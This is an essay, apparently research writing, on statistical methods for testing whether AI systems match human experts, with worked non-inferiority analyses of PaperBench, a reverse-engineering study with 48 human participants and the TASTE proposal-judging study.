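The AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the experts' on all four measures beforehand, but afterwards they scored lower on all four. Their scores also fell significantly more than those of the expert ideas. The final differences were not significant when each idea counted once, but 43 projects are too few to rule out a sizeable gap in either direction. Counting every review separately makes the experts' lead significant on most measures, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence of whether experts or the AI produce better ideas.

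The reviewers of the proposals seem to have rewarded ideas that sounded exciting. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and compared which ideas each half rated among the best and worst, the halves agreed 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

These scores are outdated as a measure of what AI can do, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, but the problem with the proxy remains. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid it by running each proposed experiment and scoring the final result, although their tasks give quick, clear feedback that real research often lacks. When they withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, the performance of two older Claude models fell by about half, but with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant.

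### Safeguards

The most direct check on assay sensitivity is a novice arm, a group of less experienced people who attempt the same tasks in the same study. Comparing their scores with the experts' scores shows whether expertise improves performance on those tasks. The EMA considers the corresponding drug trial, which has new-drug, existing-drug and placebo arms, scientifically ideal. When a trial has no placebo arm, the EMA expects researchers to compare the existing drug's results, the patients, the missing data and the departures from protocol with those of earlier trials.

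If including a group of human novices is too expensive, researchers can cheaply run an older, weaker model on the same tasks. This shows whether the scores can reveal a large difference in skill, but not whether they distinguish human experts from novices.

In blinded grading, the graders do not know whether a person or an AI produced the work. According to the FDA guidance, such knowledge can affect, among other things, how observers judge results, which results they leave out and which statistical analysis they choose. Jaffe and Sherburn also blinded the AI programmer in their study by not telling it whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

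Blinding protects less against bias in a non-inferiority study than in a superiority study. A blinded grader cannot favour the AI, but a cautious or uninterested one can give all the solutions similar marks, which makes the AI and the experts look equal. Researchers can guard against this by mixing in solutions of known quality, some with deliberate faults. They can also use the grader's marks for these solutions to estimate the sensitivity and specificity that the grading formula needs.

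Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Equal budgets are harder to define. Experts and AI systems in *TasteVal* each had 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours in total, but a run by Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. Matching spending instead would give the AI about 32 times as much money. Either comparison is valid, but researchers should choose one before they collect the data and report the other if they can.

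Readers can detect these biases only if researchers describe the human baseline in enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, which they say would be easy to extend to AI research. On the human baseline, it asks developers to report:

- who the participants were and how the developer recruited them;
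- how they performed, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- how the developer got them to perform at their best, for example through training or pay.

Under the standard, reports should also give the number of AI runs, representative statistics such as the mean and the maximum, and the agreement between human graders. Readers can then see whether a study compared an AI's best run with an average expert. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed comparison can still meet it. A companion assessment, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), found that three developers' reports from spring 2025 differed noticeably from the standard.

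## Small samples of tasks, experts and runs

A study that avoids all these biases can still measure the gap badly by chance. The AI may have a few lucky runs, an expert may have a bad day, or the tasks may happen to suit one side. These accidents average out in a large study. But expert time is expensive and good research tasks take weeks to write, so comparisons of AI with researchers are usually small.

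### Three sources of random error

Suppose a study has T tasks, and each task gets h expert attempts and r AI runs. If all the attempts are independent, the variance of the measured gap (the square of its standard error) is

variance = σ_T²/T + σ_H²/(T × h) + σ_R²/(T × r)

Here σ_T is the standard deviation of the true gap across tasks, and σ_H and σ_R are the standard deviations of expert and AI scores, respectively, on the same task. Adding a task reduces all three terms, while adding an AI run reduces only the last, which is often small already because runs are cheap.

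A study roughly the size of *TasteVal* might have 8 tasks, with 3 expert attempts and 10 AI runs per task. If the standard deviations are 0.30 for the gap across tasks, 0.35 for expert attempts and 0.25 for AI runs, the three variance terms are 0.0113, 0.0051 and 0.0008. About two-thirds of the variance then comes from the choice of tasks and only 5% from the AI runs. The standard error is 0.13. If the measured gap is exactly zero, the one-sided 95% lower bound is −0.25, so the study rules out only shortfalls larger than 0.25. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

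| Design | Lower bound when the measured gap is zero |
|---|---|
| 8 tasks, 3 expert attempts and 10 runs each | −0.25 |
| The same, with unlimited runs | −0.24 |
| The same, with unlimited expert attempts | −0.21 |
| 16 tasks, 3 expert attempts and 10 runs each | −0.16 |
| 24 tasks, 1 expert attempt and 10 runs each | −0.16 |

Spreading the original 24 expert attempts over 24 tasks is therefore as good as doubling the tasks and paying for 48 attempts.

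The formula assumes that a different expert makes each attempt. If four people make all 24 attempts, and half of the variance in expert scores comes from lasting differences in skill, the standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.17. Adding tasks doesn't remove this extra error, because four experts who happen to be unusually good will be unusually good on most of the tasks.

### When the tasks count as fixed

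Researchers can drop the first term of the formula if they care only about the tasks in the study. A company that wants an AI to take over eight particular jobs can test it on those eight, and the choice of tasks then adds no error. In the example, the lower bound improves from −0.25 to about −0.13. But the claim is then only that the AI matches experts on these eight tasks. Researchers who claim that it matches experts at machine learning research are treating the tasks as a sample, so they must include the first term.

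Published error bars often leave out the error from sampling tasks. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1 averaged 13.2%, with a reported standard error of 0.3 points across repeated runs on the same 20 papers. The run-by-run scores in the paper's appendix imply a standard error of about 1 point across runs, and 1.7 points if the 20 papers are treated as a sample from a larger set.

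The marking schemes for the 20 papers in *PaperBench* contain 8,316 requirements in total. Starace and colleagues argue that the number of papers therefore understates the size of the test. But the requirements for one paper are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands the method will fail many of them together. If any two requirements from the same paper have a correlation of just 0.1, the 8,316 provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. Dividing the schemes more finely would hardly raise that figure, while doubling the number of papers would double it.

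Even a study that includes the task term can generalise only to tasks like its own. For *PaperBench*, the researchers excluded papers that needed several machines, closed models or new data from people. They then approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help write the marking schemes. The results apply at best to other papers that would have passed this selection.

### How many attempts a study needs

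The required sample size follows from two distances. To pass a non-inferiority test, the measured gap must lie at least z₁₋α standard errors above −δ, where z₁₋α is 1.96 for a false positive rate (α) of 2.5%. If the true gap is zero, 80% of studies will measure a gap no more than 0.84 standard errors below zero. A study therefore has 80% power if the margin is at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide. With n attempts on each side and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ√(2/n), which gives

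n = 2σ²(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)²/δ²

where β is the chance of missing a true match, here 20%. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.25 and eight hours per expert attempt.

| Margin | Attempts per side | Expert hours | Expert hours with unlimited AI runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 25 | 200 | 104 |
| 0.12 | 69 | 552 | 280 |
| 0.06 | 273 | 2,184 | 1,096 |

Halving the margin quadruples the expert time needed. At $100 an hour, the rate that Starace and colleagues assume for expert graders, testing with a margin of 0.12 takes about $55,000 of expert time, and a margin of 0.06 takes about $218,000. Extra AI runs are cheap, but they can cut these costs by at most half because they remove only the AI's share of the error.

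The required sample size is also sensitive to the formula's assumption that the AI and the experts perform equally well. If the AI is truly 0.04 behind, it is only 0.08 away from a margin of 0.12, and the study needs 154 attempts per side. If the AI is 0.04 ahead, the study needs only 39 per side.

These figures leave out variation between tasks, so they suit a study whose tasks are fixed. To generalise to other tasks with a margin of 0.12, the study in the earlier example would need about 75 tasks with three expert attempts each, or 1,800 expert hours. With one attempt per task, it would need about 120 tasks but only 960 hours.

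The better choice depends on the cost of making a task. The cheapest number of expert attempts per task is roughly

h = √((σ_H²/σ_T²) × (cost of a task / cost of an attempt))

If making a new task takes as long as an expert's attempt at it, one attempt per task is best. Starace and colleagues report that each marking scheme took many tens of hours to make. If a task takes 50 hours to make and an attempt takes eight, the formula gives about three attempts per task.

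### Three papers in PaperBench

*PaperBench* also includes a human baseline, but the comparison is too small to establish much, even though the measured gap is large. Eight people with, or working towards, a doctorate in machine learning made three attempts at each of four papers. They worked part-time and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After a week, the *PaperBench* team graded the attempts and continued only the best one on each paper.

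On three of the papers, the best of three expert attempts continued to 48 hours of work. These attempts averaged 41.4%, and o1 averaged 26.6% on the same papers, 14.8 points lower. Because only the best attempts are counted, the human average is higher than a typical expert's. Only one attempt per paper reached 48 hours, so we also can't estimate how much experts vary at that point.

With three tasks, the one-sided 95% lower and upper bounds lie 1.7 standard deviations of the task-level gap below and above the measured gap. If the gap had a standard deviation of 10 points across papers, the bounds would be about −32 and +2, and we could not even conclude from a gap of nearly 15 points that o1 was worse than the experts' best attempts. That conclusion would require a standard deviation below about 9 points.

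The scores don't show how current models perform, since o1 dates from 2024. Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for later results on this comparison in September 2026 and found none. Two newer systems have been compared with the *PaperBench* experts, but both comparisons reuse the human scores from 2025. They also use a cheaper version of the benchmark, which grades the code without running it. The experts' best attempts scored 72.4% on the code, but only 20.4% on running the experiments and 8.9% on matching the published results.

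*DeepCode* (2025) reports that its system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 75.9% on the three papers, and concludes that the system surpasses experts with doctorates. The lead is 3.5 points, which is smaller than the reported error of 4.5 points on the system's own score. *DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lead of 5.4 points for a system built on GPT-5.4.

The two systems' scores on individual papers give a rough idea of how much such gaps vary. *DeepRepro* is 8 points behind *DeepCode* on one of the three papers, 1 point ahead on another and 6 points ahead on the third, so the gaps have a standard deviation of 7 points. Part of this variation may come from the use of different judge models. If the gap between an AI and experts varies as much, the lower bound is 12 points below the measured gap, and *DeepRepro*'s 5.4-point lead over the experts is compatible with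 a true shortfall of about 6 points.

Three papers are too few to show that these systems are better than the experts were, though they may well be, especially since the comparison is with the experts' best attempts. Today's experts would also have much better AI assistants.

### Intervals and tests for a few tasks

The simplest sound analysis starts by averaging the AI runs and the expert attempts separately on each task, then subtracting one average from the other to get one gap per task. The standard deviation of these gaps reflects the error from sampling tasks, experts and runs, as long as different people attempt different tasks.

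Small samples require a higher critical value, which comes from the t distribution. The table shows how far the lower bound lies below the measured gap, in standard deviations of the task-level gap.

| Tasks | Normal curve, 95% bound | t distribution, 95% bound | t distribution, 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.69 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
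| 50 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

A test at the 95% level that uses the normal curve has a false positive rate of 12% instead of 5% with three tasks, and about 7% with eight. By 20 tasks, the excess is small.

The t distribution assumes that the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, and five tasks are too few to check this. A permutation test instead assumes that the gaps are distributed symmetrically. It adds the margin to every task's gap, so that under the null hypothesis the results centre on zero and each is as likely to be negative as positive. It then tries every combination of plus and minus signs and counts how often the average is at least as high as the observed one.

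Suppose that the gaps on five tasks are +0.20, +0.10, 0, −0.05 and −0.30, and that the margin is 0.25. Adding the margin to each gap gives 0.45, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and −0.05. A permutation test compares the average of these values with the averages from all 32 combinations of their signs. Only two combinations have an average this high or higher, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. A t test on the same data gives 0.02. The permutation test is stricter here because one task fell beyond the margin, and with five tasks it can show non-inferiority at the 5% level only if no task does. With three tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, and the test needs at least five tasks to show non-inferiority at the 5% level and six at the 2.5% level.

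### Pass/fail scores

The usual normal approximation for a success rate, the Wald interval, is very inaccurate when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. If an AI solves ten tasks out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If the experts also solve ten out of ten, the AI passes a non-inferiority test based on these estimates with any margin, however small.

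A score interval avoids this by asking which true success rates are compatible with the result, and by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate rate. The most common version is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ten successes out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. Combining the Wilson intervals for the AI and the experts gives a lower limit of about −0.28 for the gap, so two perfect scores on ten tasks still leave room for a large shortfall.

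When the AI and the experts attempt the same tasks, only the tasks that one side solves and the other does not give information about the gap. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends an interval by Bonett and Price for such data. The method adds one imaginary task that only the AI solved and one that only the experts solved, then applies the normal formula. If each side attempts 20 tasks once, and only the AI solves three of them and only the experts solve five, the measured gap is −0.10 and the one-sided 95% lower bound is −0.33.

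Arawjo bases the recommendation on simulations with 15 to 100 items, covering pass/fail results, continuous scores and ratings. The Wilson interval did best for single success rates, and a t interval adapted to a scale from 0 to 1 did best for continuous scores. Such guidance is needed because, according to a finding Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

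Arawjo's software does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the eight-task example. The cutoff is partly a matter of judgment, and the simulations do not show that a t interval from eight tasks is useless.

Expert grading can also limit the sample. Starace and colleagues put it at about 12 hours per submission. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Arawjo adapts to small samples, lets a model grade every submission while experts grade a random subset. The average difference between the two grades on that subset then corrects the model's overall average. If n of N submissions have expert grades, and these have a correlation of ρ with the model's, the n grades are worth about

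n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

expert grades. With 25 of 100 submissions and a correlation of 0.8, the 25 grades are worth about 48. The saving is only in grading, and the study still needs as many tasks and attempts.

### Where the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap, which draws artificial samples from the data, needs enough data to represent the shape of their distribution. It is popular because it seems to need no assumptions about that shape. Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples, and that for paired pass/fail results none reached its stated accuracy even with 100 items. Arawjo advises against using them with fewer than 100 items.

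A 95% bootstrap interval for an average misses the true value 25% of the time when it is based on three observations from a symmetrical distribution. The bootstrap draws artificial samples from the observations, with replacement, and the lower end of the interval cuts off the lowest 2.5% of their averages. With three observations, one artificial sample in 27 (3.7%) consists entirely of the lowest value, so the lower end is the lowest observation. By the same reasoning, the upper end is the highest observation. The interval therefore misses the true value whenever all three observations fall on the same side of it, which happens one time in four.

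Bootstrapping the wrong unit causes a similar problem in larger studies. If researchers have 80 AI runs on eight tasks and resample the runs as though they were independent, the confidence interval leaves out most of the variation between tasks. They should resample whole tasks, but eight tasks are too few for that to work well.

### Pairing and stopping early

Comparing the AI and the experts on the same tasks removes differences in difficulty that affect both. In a comparison of two models on the 20 *PaperBench* papers, for example, o1 trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points on average. The standard error of that gap is 2.0 points if the analysis pairs the scores by paper, and 2.6 points if it treats them as two separate samples. Pairing improves precision here as much as having 1.8 times as many papers would, and it requires no extra data.

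A person cannot attempt the same task twice without learning from the first attempt, so a human study has to pair attempts by task and use different people. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares people working with and without an AI agent in this way. Five evaluators made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 papers. The study randomly assigned evaluators to papers, and each paper had at least one attempt with the agent and one without. This design spreads a modest number of attempts over many tasks. Its weakness is that it had only five evaluators, who were also among the study's authors and had chosen the papers.

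Researchers can also save expert time by collecting attempts in stages and stopping early if the result is clear. They have to plan for this, because testing at the 2.5% level both halfway through and at the end raises the overall false positive rate to about 4%. A common correction, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, keeps the overall rate at 2.5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.003 halfway and below 0.024 at the end. If the AI and the experts perform equally well, a study planned with 69 attempts per side would stop halfway about one time in five, and the rule would reduce its power only slightly.

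Any decision to stop testing must apply to the whole comparison. *PaperBench* stopped individual participants who were behind after a week, which saved money but meant that the baseline consisted of selected attempts.

### Equivalence from three runs

A formal equivalence test can rest on very little data. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested whether encouraging language models to reason for longer helps them solve puzzles that require exact tracking of many steps. They ran each prompt three times. Across 12 models, encouragement raised average accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points, and they report that TOST with a 5-point margin was consistent with equivalence.

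Guo and colleagues point out that the bootstrap fails with three runs, so they report standard deviations instead, which are enough to reconstruct the test. OpenAI's model o3-mini averaged 42.1% without encouragement and 43.1% with it, with standard deviations of 2.2 and 2.1 points. The difference is 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.76, which puts it (5 − 1.0)/1.76 = 2.3 standard errors below the upper margin of 5 points. The t distribution gives a p-value of 0.04, while the normal distribution would give 0.01. With the t distribution, the model passes at the 5% level but not at the 2.5% level.

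On a set of web-navigation tasks, the same model's difference was smaller, at 0.6 points, but its scores varied slightly more from run to run. The p-value is 0.06, so the test fails. Neither test result is reliable, because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If the sample standard deviation is 2.2, the 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 1 to 14.

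The three averages also hide most of the data, since each puzzle run covered 5,000 puzzles. If both prompts used the same puzzles, comparing the results puzzle by puzzle would measure the effect far more precisely and show how it varies between puzzles. Comparisons with human experts rarely have this much additional data to analyze, and if one has only three tasks, reanalysis cannot add more.

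## A non-inferiority test of AI agents against human reverse engineers

Few comparisons of AI agents with skilled people state a margin and test against it. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) does both for software reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled file, without the source code. Security analysts do this with malware and commercial software.

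The results come from reverse engineering rather than machine learning research, so they are not direct evidence about whether AI can do an AI researcher's job. But both kinds of work involve exploring an unfamiliar system with specialised tools, forming and checking hypotheses, and writing up the findings. Skilled people are scarce in both fields, so the statistical problems are much the same.

### Two programs, 48 people and nine models

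The human scores came from an earlier experiment by largely the same team. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people, half self-described experts and half novices, to reverse engineer two small programs written for the study. RPC is a server that receives encrypted commands, and Secrets is an encrypted file manager. Each has a weakness that lets an outsider read a protected file. Participants could read the code in IDA Pro, a standard reverse-engineering tool, but could not run the program. They then explained in writing how to read the protected file, and received a $50 gift card regardless of the quality of their answer.

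The marking scheme has seven yes/no items for each program. On RPC, three are for naming standard algorithms the program uses, and one is for noticing that it derives a secret from the current time, which makes the secret guessable.

Doria and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine AI models, which used IDA Pro and, like the human reverse engineers, could not run anything. Each model attempted each program five times. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the write-ups. Three people checked 200 of its item-by-item judgments on the agents' work, and 94.5% matched their consensus.

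Doria and colleagues used the ten best human performers on each program as the baseline. They ran a one-sided Welch test at the 5% level against the null hypothesis that an agent's average is at least one point below the humans' average. Their main comparison used a "frontier" group of three equally weighted models, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tested all nine models separately.

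### Who passed

The table gives average scores out of seven and the one-sided 95% lower bound for the gap. An agent passes if the bound is above −1. The bounds for single models are reconstructed from the published averages and standard deviations and are not corrected for multiple tests.

| | RPC score | RPC lower bound | Secrets score | Secrets lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 people | 6.7 | | 5.5 | |
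| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | −0.36 | 6.0 | +0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | −0.64 | 6.0 | −0.22 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | −0.64 | 6.2 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | −6.6 | 3.2 | −3.1 |
| Frontier group | 5.2 | −2.21 | 5.07 | −0.92 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | | 3.3 | |

The frontier group failed on RPC, with a gap of −1.50 (p = 0.889). It narrowly passed on Secrets, with a gap of −0.43 (p = 0.029). It would have failed on Secrets with a margin of 0.9, or with the 2.5% false positive rate that drug regulators use, which would have put the lower bound at −1.02.

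The group result depends mostly on which models were chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored far below the other two. Without it, the group would have averaged 6.7 on RPC, the same as the top ten people.

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, a model with publicly available weights, each passed on both programs. Nine models and two programs make 18 tests, so Doria and colleagues adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the passes. The largest adjusted p-value for these three models was 0.024, so all six passes would hold even at the 2.5% level. With the correction, they would also hold if the margin were somewhat tighter, down to just under 0.9. The three models were also much faster than the top people, averaging about 11 minutes per program, while the people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

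In a follow-up experiment, Doria and colleagues put a program's entire code into the prompt, so the models no longer had to fetch it piece by piece. They counted a model as reaching the human level only if it improved significantly on its earlier score and passed the non-inferiority test. A non-significant difference from the human score did not count as parity. Gemma 4 31B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, met both conditions on RPC. Its average score rose from 3.2 to 6.8 or 7.0, depending on which tool had translated the compiled file into readable code. A finding that a model is inferior can therefore depend on the tools it was given.

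### What one point is worth

Doria and colleagues chose a margin of one point because it corresponds to one item in the marking scheme, and even strong human performers sometimes miss an item. Basing the margin on differences between people is a flaw because the test compares averages, and an occasional omission lowers an average by much less than a point. The published figures for RPC imply that seven of the top ten people got full marks and three missed one item, which lowered the group's average by 0.3 points. To fall a point behind them, an agent would have to miss, on average, one more item per run than they did.

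One point is also a large part of the gap between good and middling performers. The top ten lead the middle 28 by 2.5 points on RPC and 2.2 on Secrets, so the margin is 40% to 45% of the gap. Doria and colleagues sorted people into these groups by their results, which guarantees a large lead even if luck decided much of the order. The margin may therefore fail the convention of retaining half of an expert's advantage, even though it is less than half of the measured gap.

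The difference between self-described experts and novices avoids this problem, since people chose those labels before they were scored. In Basque and colleagues' data, the experts lead by 1.59 points on RPC and 1.75 on Secrets, on a scale that includes an eighth point for a fully correct solution. A one-point margin is about 60% of that lead. Requiring AI to retain half the lead would reduce the margin to 0.8 or 0.9 points, or less with a cautious estimate of the lead. The frontier group would then fail on both programs, and the three strongest models would be close to the passing threshold on RPC after correcting for 18 tests.

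The items are not equally important, either. An agent that always overlooks the guessable secret in RPC but gets everything else right would average 6.0, only 0.7 behind the top ten. In a large enough study, it would pass without ever finding the weakness that the exercise is about. GPT-5.5 Pro scored exactly 6 on Secrets in all five runs, so it missed an item every time. How much that matters depends on the item, because failing to see how one user can read another's files is far more serious than failing to name a hash function.

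The scheme may also suit language models, because five of the 14 items require naming a standard algorithm. Basque and colleagues found that even the models of 2024 and 2025 named functions that implement such algorithms more accurately than people did (85% correct against 66%). They had added the eighth point partly for people who understood a program without spelling out every detail, but Doria and colleagues compared only the other seven points.

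### Who the top ten were

Doria and colleagues ranked people by score divided by time taken, but compared them with the agents on score alone. In principle, this ranking could select fast workers with mediocre scores over slow ones with perfect scores, which would make the baseline too easy to match.

The effect seems small in practice. Nobody in the RPC group scored below 6, and the group took longer than the average participant (75 minutes against 68), so the ranking evidently favoured high scores more than speed. On RPC, the baseline could rise by at most 0.3 points, from 6.7 to the maximum of 7. On Secrets, the published standard deviations allow a rise of about the same size. That would not change the result for the three strongest models, which are ahead on Secrets, but a rise of only 0.1 would turn the frontier group's pass into a failure.

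Some of the top ten may have had help from an AI. In the original experiment, each person could use a language model on one of the two programs, chosen at random. Doria and colleagues ranked all 48 people on each program, although they later describe the ten strongest as unassisted. When Basque and colleagues similarly ranked people working with AI help, half of the top ten were novices. A "top human" is therefore someone who did well on that program, possibly with a chatbot from 2024 or 2025, and may not be an experienced professional.

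Even so, the top ten are a demanding standard, because picking the best results after the fact selects for luck as well as skill, as a best-of-k score does for an AI. The average self-described expert scored 5.4 on RPC and 4.2 on Secrets, even with the extra point available. The three strongest models each beat those averages by more than a point. So the evidence that these models match an average expert on these two programs is stronger than the evidence that they match the top ten.

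The test also treats the ten people as a random sample, although they were selected for their high scores. If the researchers had recruited a different 48 people, both the score needed to reach the top ten and the scores of those who reached it would have changed. The calculation leaves out the variation in the cutoff, so the standard errors are somewhat too small.

### Scores near the maximum

The top people scored 6.7 out of 7 on RPC and the best agents scored 6.6 to 6.8, so both groups are close to the maximum. RPC can still distinguish strong performers from weak ones, since the bottom ten people averaged 1.7 and two of the models scored zero on every run. But because RPC is too easy for the best people and the best agents, it can't show whether one group understands programs more deeply than the other.

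The ceiling also affects one of the study's equivalence tests. Doria and colleagues changed IDA Pro to return the original source code, and used TOST with a margin of one point to check whether the three strongest models still performed about the same. On RPC, their average rose by 0.27 points (90% interval 0.01 to 0.53), which is slightly better but within the equivalence margin. However, the three models had averaged 6.67 before the change and could not have gained more than 0.33, so the improvement of a point or more that half of the test is meant to rule out was already impossible.

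### Five runs at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing each word. Doria and colleagues set it to 0, which makes runs as repeatable as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on RPC still varied, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. But GPT-5.5 Pro's five scores on Secrets were identical, so all the uncertainty in that comparison comes from the ten people's scores.

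The spread of the five runs shows how consistently a model handles the same program with the same instructions. It doesn't measure how the score would change if someone reworded the prompt or slightly altered the program.

### From two programs to reverse engineering

Each test treats its program as fixed, so passing it supports a claim only about that program, RPC or Secrets. To support a claim about reverse engineering in general, the analysis has to treat the two programs as a sample of two. Using the t distribution for two observations, the one-sided 95% lower bound for the average gap is −0.96 for GPT-5.5 Pro, −1.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −2.2 for Kimi K3. GPT-5.5 Pro passes narrowly, and only because its two gaps, +0.1 and +0.5, happened to be close together.

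The models may also have seen the programs before. The source code was public before the training of some of them ended, and Doria and colleagues say they cannot rule out an effect. When IDA Pro returned the original source code, the three strongest models opened fewer functions, 65% instead of 89% on RPC and 33% instead of 73% on Secrets. This is weak evidence against outright recall, because the models would have had less reason to change their behavior if they already knew the code.

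Program size is also a concern because the agents' way of working suits small programs. In a typical RPC session by one of the three strongest models, only 8% of function views were of code the model had already opened, compared with 86% for the top people. The agents read nearly everything once and relied on keeping it in their context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at a time. RPC and Secrets have 26 functions each and fit easily. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that the translated code would overfill a million-token window for 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications.

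Larger programs are much harder for models. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduces SRE-Bench, a set of 19 private programs that experts wrote from scratch so that no model could have seen them. They average 16,900 lines of code, while RPC and Secrets have fewer than 500 each, and many versions include protections against analysis. On Vals AI's results page, *SRE Bench* (2026), the standard GPT-5.5, not the Pro version that matched the top ten people, completed all six tasks on 11% of the network-protocol versions and on at most 2% of the versions in games, malware and file compression. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol completed 66% of the network-protocol versions but none of the games. People might do no better on these programs, but finding out would require a separate human baseline, with many more hours per attempt than RPC or Secrets required.

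## Three AI-versus-researcher comparisons recast as formal tests

Most studies that compare AI with AI researchers set no margin, but they often publish enough figures for someone else to run the test. Three 2026 studies by Anthropic staff and research fellows compare AI with people who do AI safety research. The AI did worse in one and much better in the other two. The gaps, intervals and p-values below are new calculations from the published figures, not results the three teams reported. The margins are illustrative and were chosen after the results were known.

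### Judging research proposals

Researchers have to choose which projects to pursue, and no quick experiment can show who chose well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) therefore measured how often language models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. They concluded that the models do worse than people.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, who reported strong confidence, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

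The human baseline came from the researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. Their scores agreed with the correct answer on 77.4% of 85 pairs and gave no preference on the other seven. Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, getting 60% of the 92 pairs correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap is 60 − 77.4 = −17.4 points. If every pair were independent, its standard error would be

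√(0.60 × 0.40/92 + 0.774 × 0.226/85) = 0.068

or 6.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −31 to −4. The whole interval lies below zero, so Fable 5 did worse than the researchers.

It is less clear how much worse Fable 5 is than the researchers. A margin of 10 points is about half of a cautious estimate of the researchers' lead over guessing, since the lower end of the interval for their 77.4% is 68.5%, or 18.5 points above chance. With that margin, the non-inferiority statistic is (−17.4 + 10)/6.8, or −1.1, but it would have to be above +1.645 to pass. Fable 5 would have passed only with a margin of about 29 points at the 5% level, or 31 at the 2.5% level. But the study doesn't show a shortfall of more than 10 points either, because the interval for the gap extends up to −4. If the true gap were exactly −10, about one study in seven would measure a gap of −17.4 or worse.

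Showing that a model is within 10 points of the researchers would take about 220 independent pairs per group by the usual sample-size formula. This assumes a true score of 77% for both, a 5% false positive rate and 80% power.

Comparing Fable 5 and the researchers pair by pair hardly reduces the standard error. Baig and colleagues report Fable 5's accuracy separately for pairs on which most of the other researchers' scores supported the correct answer and pairs on which most went against it. These figures imply that the researchers were right and Fable 5 wrong on about 23 pairs, and the reverse on nine. On the 85 shared pairs, the gap is −16 points with a standard error of 6.6, almost the same as before. A pair-by-pair comparison is more precise only if both sides find the same pairs difficult, and Fable 5 did nearly as well where the researchers went against the correct answer (56%) as where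 they supported it (64%).

A more serious problem is that the pairs overlap. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and four of these appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one proposal can lose many pairs. An interval that accounted for this overlap would be wider than −31 to −4, and it would include zero if the overlap reduced the effective number of pairs by about 40%. The table shows how the result changes with the choice of pairs, but its intervals also treat the pairs as independent.

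| Pairs | Fable 5 | Researchers | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 77% | −17 (−31 to −4) |
| All for Fable 5; for researchers, the 50 pairs in which another person scored both proposals | 60% | 83% | −23 (−37 to −9) |
| The 52 without the four most frequent proposals | 62% | 70% | −8 (−26 to +10) |
| Only those from different research questions | 69% | 76% | −7 (−22 to +8) |

No row shows a shortfall of more than 10 points, and two show none. The last row leaves out 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 got only 31% of these pairs right when it could see the question, against 82% for the researchers. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question, even when instructed not to. Hiding the question raised Fable 5's score on these pairs to 47%. The 69% in the last row is a favourable figure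 chosen after the results were known, but it suggests that a specific and perhaps correctable tendency causes much of the gap.

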